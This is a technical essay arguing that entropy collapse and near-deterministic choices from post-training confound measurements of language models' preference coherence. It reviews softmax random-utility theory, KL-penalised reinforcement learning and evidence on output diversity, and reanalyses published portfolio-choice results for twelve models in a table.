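# Entropy collapse and near-deterministic choices as a confound in measuring the preference coherence of language models

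## How preference coherence is tested and why randomness in the answers matters

Preference coherence is the degree to which an agent's choices fit one consistent ranking of the options. Researchers mostly test it in large language models by asking many two-option questions and scoring how consistent the answers are. But models answer with some randomness, and the common scores depend on that randomness as well as on the underlying ranking.

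Two hypothetical models both rank option a above b and b above c. In every pair, the first model picks the higher-ranked option 60% of the time, and the second picks it 99% of the time. If each model is asked to compare each pair once, its answers can form a cycle, with a over b, b over c and c over a, or the reverse. The first model's answers do this 24% of the time, almost as often as coin flips would (25%), while the second model's do it about 1% of the time. Anyone who treats cycles as a sign of incoherence will conclude that the second model is far more coherent, even though both models have the same ranking.

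### Choice probabilities, entropy and temperature

The basic tool is the forced-choice question. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models such questions. They described two states of the world, labeled A and B, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and told the model to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. In other studies, the answer has a consequence. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had the model choose one of two tasks and then start work on it.

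A model may pick the other option when asked the same question again, so a single answer is weak evidence of its preference. Researchers therefore measure the choice probability p(x,y), which is how often the model picks x over y when asked repeatedly. They can estimate it by repeating the question or, if they have access to the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible replies, read it directly from those.

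Two measures show how far a choice probability p is from a coin toss. The log-odds gap is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which is zero when the model is indifferent, 0.41 at 60% and 4.60 at 99%. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For two options it equals −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), which is one bit at 50-50 and zero if the model always picks the same option. A 60-40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to that of a coin toss, while a 99-1 split has 0.08 bits.

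The probabilities themselves come out of a simple calculation at the end of the model's processing. A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. As Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, explain for an audience of economists, the model first computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. Before this step the software divides every score by a setting called the temperature, τ. If A and B are the only replies in play, and their scores are u(x) and u(y), the rule reduces to

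p(x,y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y))/τ)),

and the log-odds gap is just (u(x) − u(y))/τ. Halve the temperature and every log-odds gap doubles. Close to zero, the option with the higher score wins practically every time. If the 60% model of the opening example ran at a temperature of 1, turning the temperature down to about 0.09 would make it into the 99% model, and in no pair would the order of the two scores change.

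Whoever runs the model sets the temperature, but training can also push the scores themselves further apart, which has much the same effect as lowering the temperature. Developers train a model in two broad phases. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, usually through instruction tuning (training on examples of good replies), preference optimization (training towards replies that people or automated graders preferred) and reinforcement learning (training on rewards). Nearly all the models that the public uses are post-trained. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, released a checkpoint from every one of these stages, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses those checkpoints to track how the outputs become less varied from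 stage to stage.

### What counts as coherent

The standard of coherence comes from decision theory, which defines it for an agent without randomness. Completeness requires that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. When both hold and the set of options is finite, as it is in these tests, there is a utility function that gives each option a number so that the agent prefers x to y exactly when x has the higher number. Only the order of the numbers matters at this stage.

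A violation of transitivity is a cycle. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model advising on military targets that judges hitting target A morally worse than hitting B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. No assignment of degrees of wrongness to the three targets can produce those judgments, however sensible the justification for each one sounds. Economists have a more practical worry about cycles, called the money pump. Suppose an agent holds z and prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. It will pay a little to swap z for y, a little more to swap y for x, and a little more to swap x for z, leaving it with what it started with and less money. Buchanan and Foster point out that a counterparty could do this to somebody who had delegated their decisions to a model.

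*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) points out that transitivity is a statement about fixed preferences and contains no random variables. To test a model that answers 60-40, researchers therefore have to choose a probabilistic version. One approach is to say that the model "prefers" whichever option it picks more than half the time and to look for cycles among those majorities. Neither model in the opening example has a majority cycle, so they score equally on this test. The figures of 24% and 1% are instead sampled cycle rates. A sampled cycle rate is the probability that one random answer to each of the three pairs in a triple forms a cycle.

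Strict and lenient standards can give very different results for real models. Wasson and colleagues gave five models 12 sets of moral comparisons and tested whether the choices in each set followed a single order. The lenient test required at least half of the choices in every pair to agree with the order, and the strict test required at least nine tenths. DeepSeek passed the lenient test in 9 sets and the strict test in none, while GPT-5.2 passed the lenient test in 10 and the strict test in 6. DeepSeek therefore looks rather like the 60% model, since in most sets it has an order but follows it loosely.

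The other common approach is to put the randomness into the utilities. In a random utility model each option has a fixed utility plus random noise, and the agent picks whichever total is higher on the occasion. The Thurstonian version, which Mazeika and colleagues use, gives each option a normally distributed utility with its own mean μ and variance σ². The predicted choice probability is then

p(x,y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

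where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The Bradley-Terry version uses a logistic curve in place of Φ, so the difference between two utilities is the log-odds gap. For language models this is more than a convenient analogy. Buchanan and Foster show that softmax sampling is mathematically identical to a random utility model in which the logits are the utilities and the temperature is the size of the noise (the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard choice in economics).

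They also separate the preferences from the scale of the logits. Each logit is a utility multiplied by a constant, κ, plus a term that is the same for every token and so cancels in the log-odds. At a fixed temperature, a larger κ widens every log-odds gap by the same factor. This factor, called sharpness here, determines how close to certain the choices are, but not which option is more likely to be chosen.

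### The usual procedure

Most recent studies follow Mazeika and colleagues more or less closely. The researchers draw up a list of options and pair them. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), for instance, covers all 10,296 possible pairs of 144 scenarios about education. With 500 options there would be 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues query only a selection, concentrating on pairs whose estimated utilities are close. They ask each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and ten more times with the options swapped, because many models tend to choose whichever option comes first or carries a particular letter (position bias). The share of answers that choose x is the estimate of p(x,y).

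They then fit a random utility model to these estimates, which assigns each option a number. Utility fit is the share of pairs held out from the fitting in which the language model more often picks the option with the higher number. The cycle rate is the share of randomly drawn triples of options in which the choices form a cycle. High accuracy and few cycles count as coherence. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran the procedure on seven models and four kinds of outcome. The mean held-out accuracy was 0.944, with a minimum of 0.889, which they took to mean that a single coherent utility ranking describes each model's choices well.

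Many studies also report decisiveness, the average distance of the choice probabilities from 50-50. Wang and colleagues treat it as the strength of the preferences and measure coherence separately, by the cycle rate. Mazeika and colleagues treat it as a sign of completeness, though they add that decisive preferences could still be random arrangements. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, use it to measure coherence itself. They study the damage that a certain kind of fine-tuning does to a model, and one of their measures of damage is the "loss of preference coherence", computed from the mean of |2p − 1| over the fitted choice probabilities. On Qwen3-14B this mean drops from 65.3 to 33.4 (out of 100) after the ordinary form of the training. Elsewhere they describe the drop as harm to the sharpness of the utility function, which seems more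 exact. The two models of the opening example would score 20 and 98 on this measure.

### What rests on the scores

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense", and that this happens increasingly as models get larger. The cycle rates and accuracy figures are a main part of their evidence, though they also have other evidence, such as the finding that a simple classifier can predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal activations. The Center for AI Safety's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, a newsletter issue for general readers, presented the findings as a challenge to the common view of language models as passive tools, and linked the structure in the preferences to goal-directed decision-making. Wang and colleagues, who also find that coherence rises with capability, connect the study of model preferences to alignment and to the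 question of whether AI systems have welfare. If part of the rise in the scores comes from models answering the same way more often, the scores are weaker evidence for these claims than they appear to be.

### The argument

The worry is about a confound, something that changes along with the quantity of interest and moves the measurement by itself. It can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

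1. Post-training makes a model's choices less random.
2. The usual coherence scores rise when choices become less random, even if the ranking stays fixed.
3. Published comparisons between models do not correct for this.

**Thus:** a higher coherence score does not by itself show a more coherent ranking.

A high coherence score alone does not show that a model has a preference ranking. The model may still have one, and its preferences may have become more coherent as its answers became less random.

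Premise 1 draws on research into entropy collapse, the large fall in the entropy of a model's outputs during post-training. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) treats this fall as well known. Most of the research concerns ordinary text, but the argument needs the narrower claim that answers to preference questions also become less random. One reason to expect this is that a forced-choice answer is usually a single token, and *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the probabilities for the first token of a reply grow steadily more concentrated during reinforcement learning.

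Premise 2 is almost entirely about the scores rather than language models. Algebra or a simulation can settle it for each score separately, and the answer may differ between scores. "Rise" here means a move in the direction that researchers read as more coherent, which for the cycle rate is a fall. The source of the sharpness doesn't matter to premise 2. If larger models were sharper for some reason unconnected with post-training, comparing small and large models would raise the same problem.

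Premise 3, which is about research practice, has at least one partial exception. A correction would compare models at equal sharpness, or compare each model's score with that of a perfectly ordered model of the same sharpness. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies preferences between films, does something close to the second. It compares the observed number of cycles with two simulated benchmarks. One is a fair coin, and any model with a ranking should produce fewer cycles than that. The other is a Bradley-Terry model with strengths fitted to the language model being tested. This benchmark has a perfect ranking by construction and produces cycles only through noise, so randomness in the answers does not explain any cycles beyond its count.

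## How post-training makes a model's choices less random

Premise 1 of the argument is that post-training makes a model's choices less random. The mathematics of reinforcement learning gives a reason to expect this, and a lot of evidence shows that post-trained models write less varied text. Direct measurements of two-option choices are much harder to find.

### Reinforcement learning with two options

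In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's replies with a number, the reward, and adjust the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. This can move the model far from what it learned in pretraining, so developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The penalty is a constant, β, times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical.

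Suppose that only two replies are possible, x and y, with rewards r(x) and r(y), and that the reference model picks x with probability p₀. The best new probability p is the one that maximizes

p r(x) + (1−p) r(y) − β [ p ln(p/p₀) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−p₀)) ].

The first two terms are the expected reward, and the bracket is the KL divergence. Differentiating the reward terms with respect to p gives r(x) − r(y). Differentiating the bracket gives ln(p/(1−p)) − ln(p₀/(1−p₀)), which is the new log-odds gap minus the old one (*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses the same step to study training with unreliable rewards). At the maximum the whole derivative is zero, so

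new gap = old gap + (r(x) − r(y))/β.

The result extends to any number of replies. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the general solution, in which each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β).

Because β is in the denominator, a weak penalty produces near-certain choices. If a model picks x 60% of the time, a gap of 0.41, and x earns 0.5 more reward than y, then training with β = 1 raises the gap to 0.91, and the model picks x 71% of the time. With β = 0.1, the gap rises to 5.41 and the model picks x 99.6% of the time. With β = 0.01, a reward difference of just 0.05 would have the same effect. The shift favors whichever option earns more reward, so if y had earned 0.5 more than x, the model would pick y 99% of the time at β = 0.1.

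Developers have a reason to keep the penalty weak. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on training for mathematical reasoning, tested β = 0.04, which it describes as substantially larger than its usual value. This delayed collapse but left accuracy well below that of the paper's proposed method. Many training runs drop the penalty altogether. The formula then has no finite solution, because the best policy always gives the reply with the higher reward, and the gap can keep widening as long as training continues. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximizing expected reward, which the KL penalty only opposes.

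If two replies earn the same reward, the formula preserves their relative probabilities from the base model, but real networks may not. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a network often can't represent the ideal distribution exactly, but can easily learn to produce one particular valid answer every time. The paper predicts that with a small β, training drifts towards a few such answers. A model could therefore end up consistently picking x even though neither the reward nor the base model strongly favoured it.

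Developers presumably rarely train a model on the choices that preference tests present, such as one between a kayak and a fall in global poverty, so most of the sharpness in its answers has to carry over from training on other things. The formula does not predict how much carries over.

### Multiplying old gaps or adding new ones

The reward often comes from human ratings, and people may like text partly because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They model the reward as a reply's true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, so a positive α means raters favour text that the base model is already likely to produce. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of replies from a dataset of human ratings. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score, but raters still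 tended to find the more probable reply more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5 Base.

With the base model as the reference model, this reward changes the two-option formula to

new gap = (1 + α/β) × old gap + (true reward of x − true reward of y)/β.

If the two replies are equally useful, only the first term remains. Training then multiplies every gap by the same factor, which is above one whenever α is positive. In terms of probabilities, it raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them to add up to one. This is pure sharpening. It does what a lower temperature does, and no pair changes its favourite. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 the power is 6.7, and a 60% choice becomes a 94% choice. (The numbers are only illustrative, since α depends on the scale of the ratings.)

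The second term adds new gaps, and these can change the ranking. A base model might have a majority cycle, picking a over b, b over c, and c over a, each 60% of the time. Multiplying its gaps by 6.7 preserves the cycle and raises each of these probabilities to 94%. If instead the base model's probabilities play no part in the reward, and a, b and c earn 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in every pair, with β = 0.1, the trained model picks a over b 80% of the time, b over c 80% and a over c 83%. Its choices are less random and its preferences are also more coherent, because a reward that gives each option one number is itself a ranking, and with a weak penalty it outweighs the base model's preferences. So premise 1 can be true even if some of the improvement in coherence scores is real.

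Actual post-training seems both to sharpen a model's existing tendencies and to add new ones. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random integer between 1 and N and computed the probability of each integer from the models' scores instead of sampling answers. In all 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned model was further from an even spread. Base models gave the endpoints, 1 and N, less often than the numbers in between, at 0.30 to 0.60 times the average rate. In tuned models that figure fell to 0.001 or less, which looks like sharpening of an existing tendency. The avoidance of round numbers looks like a new tendency. Base models gave multiples of 10 about as often as an even spread would (0.92 to 1.12 times, leaving out the endpoints), whereas tuned models gave them at most 0.12 times as often.

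The change can be extreme. Ansari measured the share of probability that would have to move to make a model's choices among the integers from 1 to 30 equally likely. In Gemma 3 4B, this share rose from 0.135 before tuning to 0.966 after. When the start of its answer was supplied, the tuned model chose 17 with a probability that rounds to 1.000. These results don't show that Gemma has strong, well-ordered preferences over integers.

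### The entropy law for reasoning models

The most detailed measurements of falling entropy come from models trained to reason. Developers give these models problems with answers that a program can check, and reward correct answers. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models from four families this way on mathematics and coding. The models had between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, and the KL penalty was zero by default. Entropy, averaged over the tokens the models wrote, dropped sharply at the start and then kept falling towards zero. In runs of 2,400 steps, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 steps.

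The two quantities followed a simple curve,

R = −a e^H + b,

where R is accuracy on test problems, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and training set. When no entropy remains, accuracy reaches a ceiling of b − a. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200, with an average error of about one percentage point.

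They also worked out that entropy falls when training boosts tokens that were already likely, and rises when it boosts rare ones. For example, if a model choosing between x and y picks x 60% of the time and x earns more reward, its entropy falls from the start. If y earns more, the model first has to pass through 50-50, so entropy rises to one bit before it falls. In the experiments, the likely tokens were mostly the ones that training favoured, and entropy fell almost throughout. To that extent, the training strengthened tendencies that the base models already had.

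Work from 2026 suggests that entropy and performance are less closely linked than earlier results implied. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) finds that updates towards better-than-average replies tend to lower entropy, and updates away from worse-than-average ones tend to raise it. Entropy therefore collapses by default once the first kind of update dominates, but on this analysis changes in entropy are not directly related to performance. In experiments on Qwen2.5-3B, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) finds that average entropy does not rise or fall steadily with reasoning performance. A drop may mean that the model makes fewer errors, uses less redundant wording, or has lost other correct ways of solving the problem. Cui and colleagues did not regard their own law as universal, since work with other models and training data had found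 different patterns.

Entropy collapse can also be avoided. Cui and colleagues penalized changes only in the small fraction of tokens that contributed most to it. This kept entropy more than ten times higher than the level at which it plateaued in ordinary training, and the average score of Qwen2.5-32B on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.8 to 52.2. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) balances the updates that raise entropy against those that lower it, and also reports better performance than existing methods, on two base models. Two developers could therefore train equally capable models that differ substantially in how random their answers are. This matters for preference research because it often compares models from different developers.

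It is less clear how far training on mathematics sharpens answers to unrelated questions. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measured entropy on the text of prompts as well as replies, and found that it fell more slowly for prompts from outside the training domain, and preference questions are well outside it. The paper also links stronger entropy collapse to worse calibration, a poorer match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 similarly found that post-training made the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions a worse guide to whether it was right.

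### Answers to open-ended prompts

Post-trained models give less varied answers. Kirk and colleagues reported this in 2024 for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from people's ratings. More recently, *From Simulation to Enaction* compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version on eight prompts that leave the topic open, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. Each model wrote 50 replies per prompt at a temperature of 1. For every prompt, the tuned version covered fewer topics, and its most common topic made up a larger share of the replies.

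The same work found that low entropy depends heavily on context. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.03 bits per token when it wrote replies in a chat, and 2.5 bits when it read ordinary web text without the chat format. Five tuned models all had lower entropy in the assistant's turns of a conversation than in the user's turns. Tuned models normally answer preference questions in the assistant's role, so preference tests measure them where their output is least random.

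Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied repetition on a larger scale. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 replies per request from each model, and scored how similar the replies were in meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's replies to the same request exceeded 0.8, whereas replies to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar replies. When asked for a metaphor about time, they mostly compared it to a river, and Jiang and colleagues described the rest as a smaller cluster around a weaver.

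Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that replies to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. They looked at pairs of replies to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. They argue that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Still, pairs in the original data passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. Their own labelling also supports part of the original finding. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models, but where the original described a second cluster, they found many less common metaphors.

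The Hivemind experiment did not compare models before and after post-training, so even if the concentration is real, the experiment can't show that post-training caused it. Not all kinds of post-training have the same effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies, can leave its output either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

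Some of the lost variety is also recoverable. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several replies, with a probability for each, instead of a single reply. In creative writing, this restored about two thirds of the base model's diversity. The tuned models could still produce a range of answers, but this range did not appear when they were asked for only one, as they are in a preference question.

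### Entropy per token, per answer and per choice

Most of this evidence concerns long replies, for which the result depends on whether uncertainty is measured per token or over the whole reply. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) argue in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* that earlier comparisons neglected length. Tuned models often write longer answers than base models, so their answers can contain more uncertainty in total even when each token contains less. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on four tasks, with 100 prompts per task and 100 replies per prompt.

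Entropy per token fell in all 12 comparisons, and by most measures it fell a lot. Entropy per whole answer fell in ten. In the other two, both story writing, it rose by 29% for Gemma-3-12B and by a statistically negligible 2% for Qwen3-8B. For Gemma, the effective number of choices per token dropped from about 8 to 2.2, but the figures imply that the average story grew from roughly 330 tokens to 1,120. Cheng and colleagues also found that differences in entropy per token corresponded to larger differences in meaning in tuned models. They conclude that fine-tuning reorganizes uncertainty as well as reducing it.

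This is a good objection to the claim that post-training makes everything a model writes less varied, but it does little to weaken premise 1, because the confound depends on a different quantity, the entropy of the choice itself. When a model has to reply with the letter A or B, every answer has the same length, and the entropy of that one token is practically the entropy of the choice. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that alignment training concentrates probability most sharply early in a reply, which is where a one-letter answer comes.

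Randomness is harder to measure if the model reasons before it answers. If only one of 200 reasoning tokens is random, and it settles with equal odds whether the model picks A or B, entropy averages 0.005 bits per token, but the choice has a full bit of entropy. A model may also word its reasoning differently every time and always pick A. Neither entropy per token nor entropy per answer shows how random the preferences are in such cases, so the final choice has to be sampled repeatedly.

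*BODHI* (2026) comes closer to the right quantity. It computes how post-training changes what it calls candidate preference entropy, the entropy of the model's choice between two possible continuations of a solution. It does this separately for trivial choices, such as the name of a variable, and substantive ones, such as which mathematical approach to take. But these are all choices about how to solve a problem, and none of the options is an outcome that the model might value.

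### Two-option choices before and after post-training

Few studies have measured the entropy of two-option preference choices in the same model before and after post-training. There is better evidence on how random tuned models' choices are. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) took 20 questions from an opinion survey and had a model answer each one 50 times as each of five personas. In 57 of the 100 question-persona combinations, all 50 answers were the same, and in 80 the most common answer came up more than 90% of the time. When the instructions asked for a random split of 70% A and 30% B, the model gave the same answer every time. These results show that near-deterministic choices are common, but the study had no base model for comparison, so it can't show whether post-training causes them.

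The closest before-and-after evidence on two-option answers concerns judgments of fact. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, mainly on judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. One test varied the stated share of AI-written texts. An ideal judge would shift its log-odds by exactly the change in the stated log-odds. The base models shifted theirs by less, and most of the post-trained models by more.

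Multiplying the log-odds by a larger common factor would produce this pattern, but post-trained models may also be more sensitive to information in the prompt. Although post-training strengthened the response, on average it made the answers worse at telling the two kinds of text apart. On a different task, judging whether negated statements were true, it corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. Post-training therefore changed which answers the models favoured as well as how strongly they responded, as it did with Ansari's integers.

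Direct evidence is scarce partly because base models often don't give usable answers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) recorded which option number each of three base models scored highest. In every set of questions, the first option won at least 94.9% of the time, and the paper left these results out of its analysis of values. Such a model looks almost perfectly consistent if one records only its top-scoring answer. But the first option may be only slightly ahead on each question, and repeated sampling would then give nearly random answers.

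## Sharpness and ranking as separate properties

A model's log-odds gaps reflect both its ranking and its sharpness. The sign of each gap shows which option the model is more likely to choose, and if one order of the options agrees with every sign, that order is the model's ranking. Sharpness is a factor common to all the gaps, so two models differ only in sharpness if every gap in one is the same positive multiple of the matching gap in the other. In the opening example, every gap is 0.41 for the 60% model and 4.60 for the 99% model, so the second is about 11 times as sharp. Multiplying a gap by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so both models have the same ranking.

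Sharpening also preserves the relative sizes of the gaps. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between a and c must equal the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c. Both opening models violate this rule because each has the same gap in all three pairs. Their rankings are transitive, but no Bradley-Terry utilities would reproduce their choices exactly at any sharpness.

### What choices can reveal

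The proof by Buchanan and Foster that softmax sampling is a random utility model is short, at least for two options. Add to each option's score a random draw multiplied by the temperature τ, and choose the option with the higher total. If the draws follow the standard Gumbel distribution, the chance that a draw falls below t is exp(−e^(−t)). Let d = (u(x) − u(y))/τ. When x's draw is ε, x wins if y's draw is below ε + d, which has probability exp(−e^(−(ε+d))). Averaging this over all values of ε, with the substitution t = e^(−ε), gives

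∫₀^∞ e^(−t(1 + e^(−d))) dt = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

which is the softmax rule. Each score is κ times a utility V, plus a term that cancels, so

p(x,y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(V(x) − V(y))/τ)).

Choice probabilities depend on κ and τ only through the ratio κ/τ. A model with κ = 2 at a temperature of 1 has the same choice probabilities as one with κ = 1 at a temperature of 0.5, so nobody could tell them apart from their answers. A researcher who knows the temperature can work out κ, but only after fixing a unit for V, since doubling every utility and halving κ leaves the probabilities unchanged.

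Choices do reveal the ratios between utility weights. Buchanan and Foster study choices between investment portfolios and assume that V = μ − βR. Here μ is the expected return in percent, R is the square of μ plus the square of the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the returns vary), and β is the model's aversion to risk. The log-odds gap between two portfolios is then

(κ/τ) Δμ − (κβ/τ) ΔR,

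where Δ stands for the difference between the two. Fitting this equation to a model's choices gives two slopes, and dividing the second by the first and reversing the sign gives β. If the slopes are 0.4 and −0.002, β is 0.005. Halving the temperature would double both slopes, to 0.8 and −0.004, and β would still be 0.005.

The same problem arises in research on human choices. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, warned marketing researchers that the unit of utility in a logit model is inversely related to the variance of the error. Two groups of consumers with identical utilities will therefore yield different coefficients if one group chooses more erratically. Many papers were comparing such coefficients directly, and Swait and Louviere proposed a test that separates a difference in scale from a difference in the underlying parameters.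 *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes a later argument that much of the apparent variety in consumers' tastes is purely a scale effect, meaning that some people choose more randomly than others.

*Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) uses a travel example to distinguish changes in scale from changes in trade-offs. If a higher income multiplies a traveller's sensitivities to time and cost by the same factor, the factor cancels, and the traveller would pay the same amount to save an hour. If income changes only the sensitivity to cost, that amount changes too. Similarly, post-training that changes only one of a model's utility weights changes its trade-offs and perhaps its ranking.

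### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster measured sharpness and several kinds of coherence in the same models, which few studies do. They tested seven open-weight models, whose internal scores they could read directly, and five proprietary ones, for which they mostly had to repeat each question 20 to 50 times. None of the models reasoned before answering in the main experiment. The 170 portfolios combined expected returns from 2% to 18% with standard deviations from 10% to 55%. Each question presented two of them as options A and B, to be answered with one letter. The researchers then repeated each question with the portfolios swapped and took half the difference between the two log-odds gaps, which cancels any constant preference for a letter or position.

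They scored the answers on six indices, each from 0 to 1:

- Completeness is the probability that the model replies with one of the offered letters.
- Reflexivity is high if the model splits its choices evenly when A and B are the same portfolio.
- Monotonicity is the share of pairs in which the model favours a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk.
- Transitivity is the share of triples in which a model that favours a over b and b over c also favours a over c.
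- Continuity checks that when a portfolio improves step by step from worse than b to better than b, the log-odds gap crosses zero on the way.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is high if the odds between two portfolios stay the same when a third portfolio, worse than both, joins the menu.

All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity, and continuity was perfect wherever the researchers could measure it. Transitivity was also high, ranging from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for four models. The models did much worse on reflexivity and IIA.

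Sharpness, κ, ranged from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B, with one percentage point of return as the unit of utility. If two portfolios differ by 10 points in utility, Llama's log-odds gap is 0.39, so it picks the better one about 60% of the time. Gemma's gap is 14.8, so it would pick the worse one less than once in a million tries.

The two models are much closer on the measures that sharpness does not affect. R², the share of the variation in a model's log-odds gaps that the fitted utility function explains, was 0.886 for Llama and 0.977 for Gemma. Multiplying every gap by the same factor would leave R² unchanged, so Gemma's small advantage does not come from its sharpness. The pseudo-R² that Buchanan and Foster report for the proprietary models is based on sampled choices and isn't comparable with these figures. Transitivity was 0.994 for Llama and 0.968 for Gemma, so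 the sharpest model was not the most transitive.

That difference amounts to only a few cycles among 180 triples, too few to conclude that sharper models are less transitive. The index is also based on which option the model favours in each pair, so a common factor can't change it. The comparison does show that a model can be nearly 40 times less sharp than another and still order portfolios at least as consistently.

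Changes of wording also suggest that sharpness and ranking are separate. In one variant, Buchanan and Foster replaced some phrases of the question with neutral synonyms. Gemma 2 9B became sharper, with κ rising from 0.249 to 0.330, while its transitivity fell from 0.986 to 0.890. Qwen 3 14B became slightly less sharp, with κ falling from 0.632 to 0.598, while its transitivity rose from 0.983 to 1.000. Ministral 3 8B's κ rose from 0.098 to 0.111, but its risk aversion fell by more than 60%, so it was applying a different utility function to the same portfolios.

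Asking the models to reason before choosing raised κ in all four models the researchers tested, from 0.039 to 0.182 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.311 to 0.608 for Qwen 3 8B. Risk aversion fell in two of the models and rose in the other two. Reasoning therefore made the choices more predictable but also changed the basis for them.

### A coherence score that falls as choices sharpen

The IIA index makes sharp models look worse. It is based on D, the change in the log-odds gap between two portfolios when the inferior third one joins the menu, and equals

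2 / (1 + e^|D|).

D is κ/τ times the change in the utility difference. If an irrelevant option distorts two models' utilities by the same amount, the sharper model has the larger D and the lower score.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.920 on this index and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.122, so Llama appears much more rational by this measure. Solving the formula for |D| gives ln(2/index − 1), or about 0.16 for Llama and 2.73 for Gemma. Dividing by κ converts these shifts into percentage points of return, about 4.1 for Llama and 1.8 for Gemma, which reverses the comparison. An irrelevant portfolio could reverse Llama's preference between two options whose returns differ by up to about 4 points, compared with about 2 points for Gemma.

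The table applies the same calculation to all twelve models, in order of sharpness. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages and are not results that Buchanan and Foster report. They are approximate because the index isn't linear in D, so inverting its average does not give the exact average shift, and because the estimates of κ come from a different set of menus.

| Model | κ | Transitivity | IIA index | Implied log-odds shift | Shift in points of return |
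|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.044 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 1.65 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.488 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.88 | 1.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 1.10 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 1.73 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.74 | 2.4 |
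| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.284 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 1.09 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 1.63 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.48 | 3.0 |
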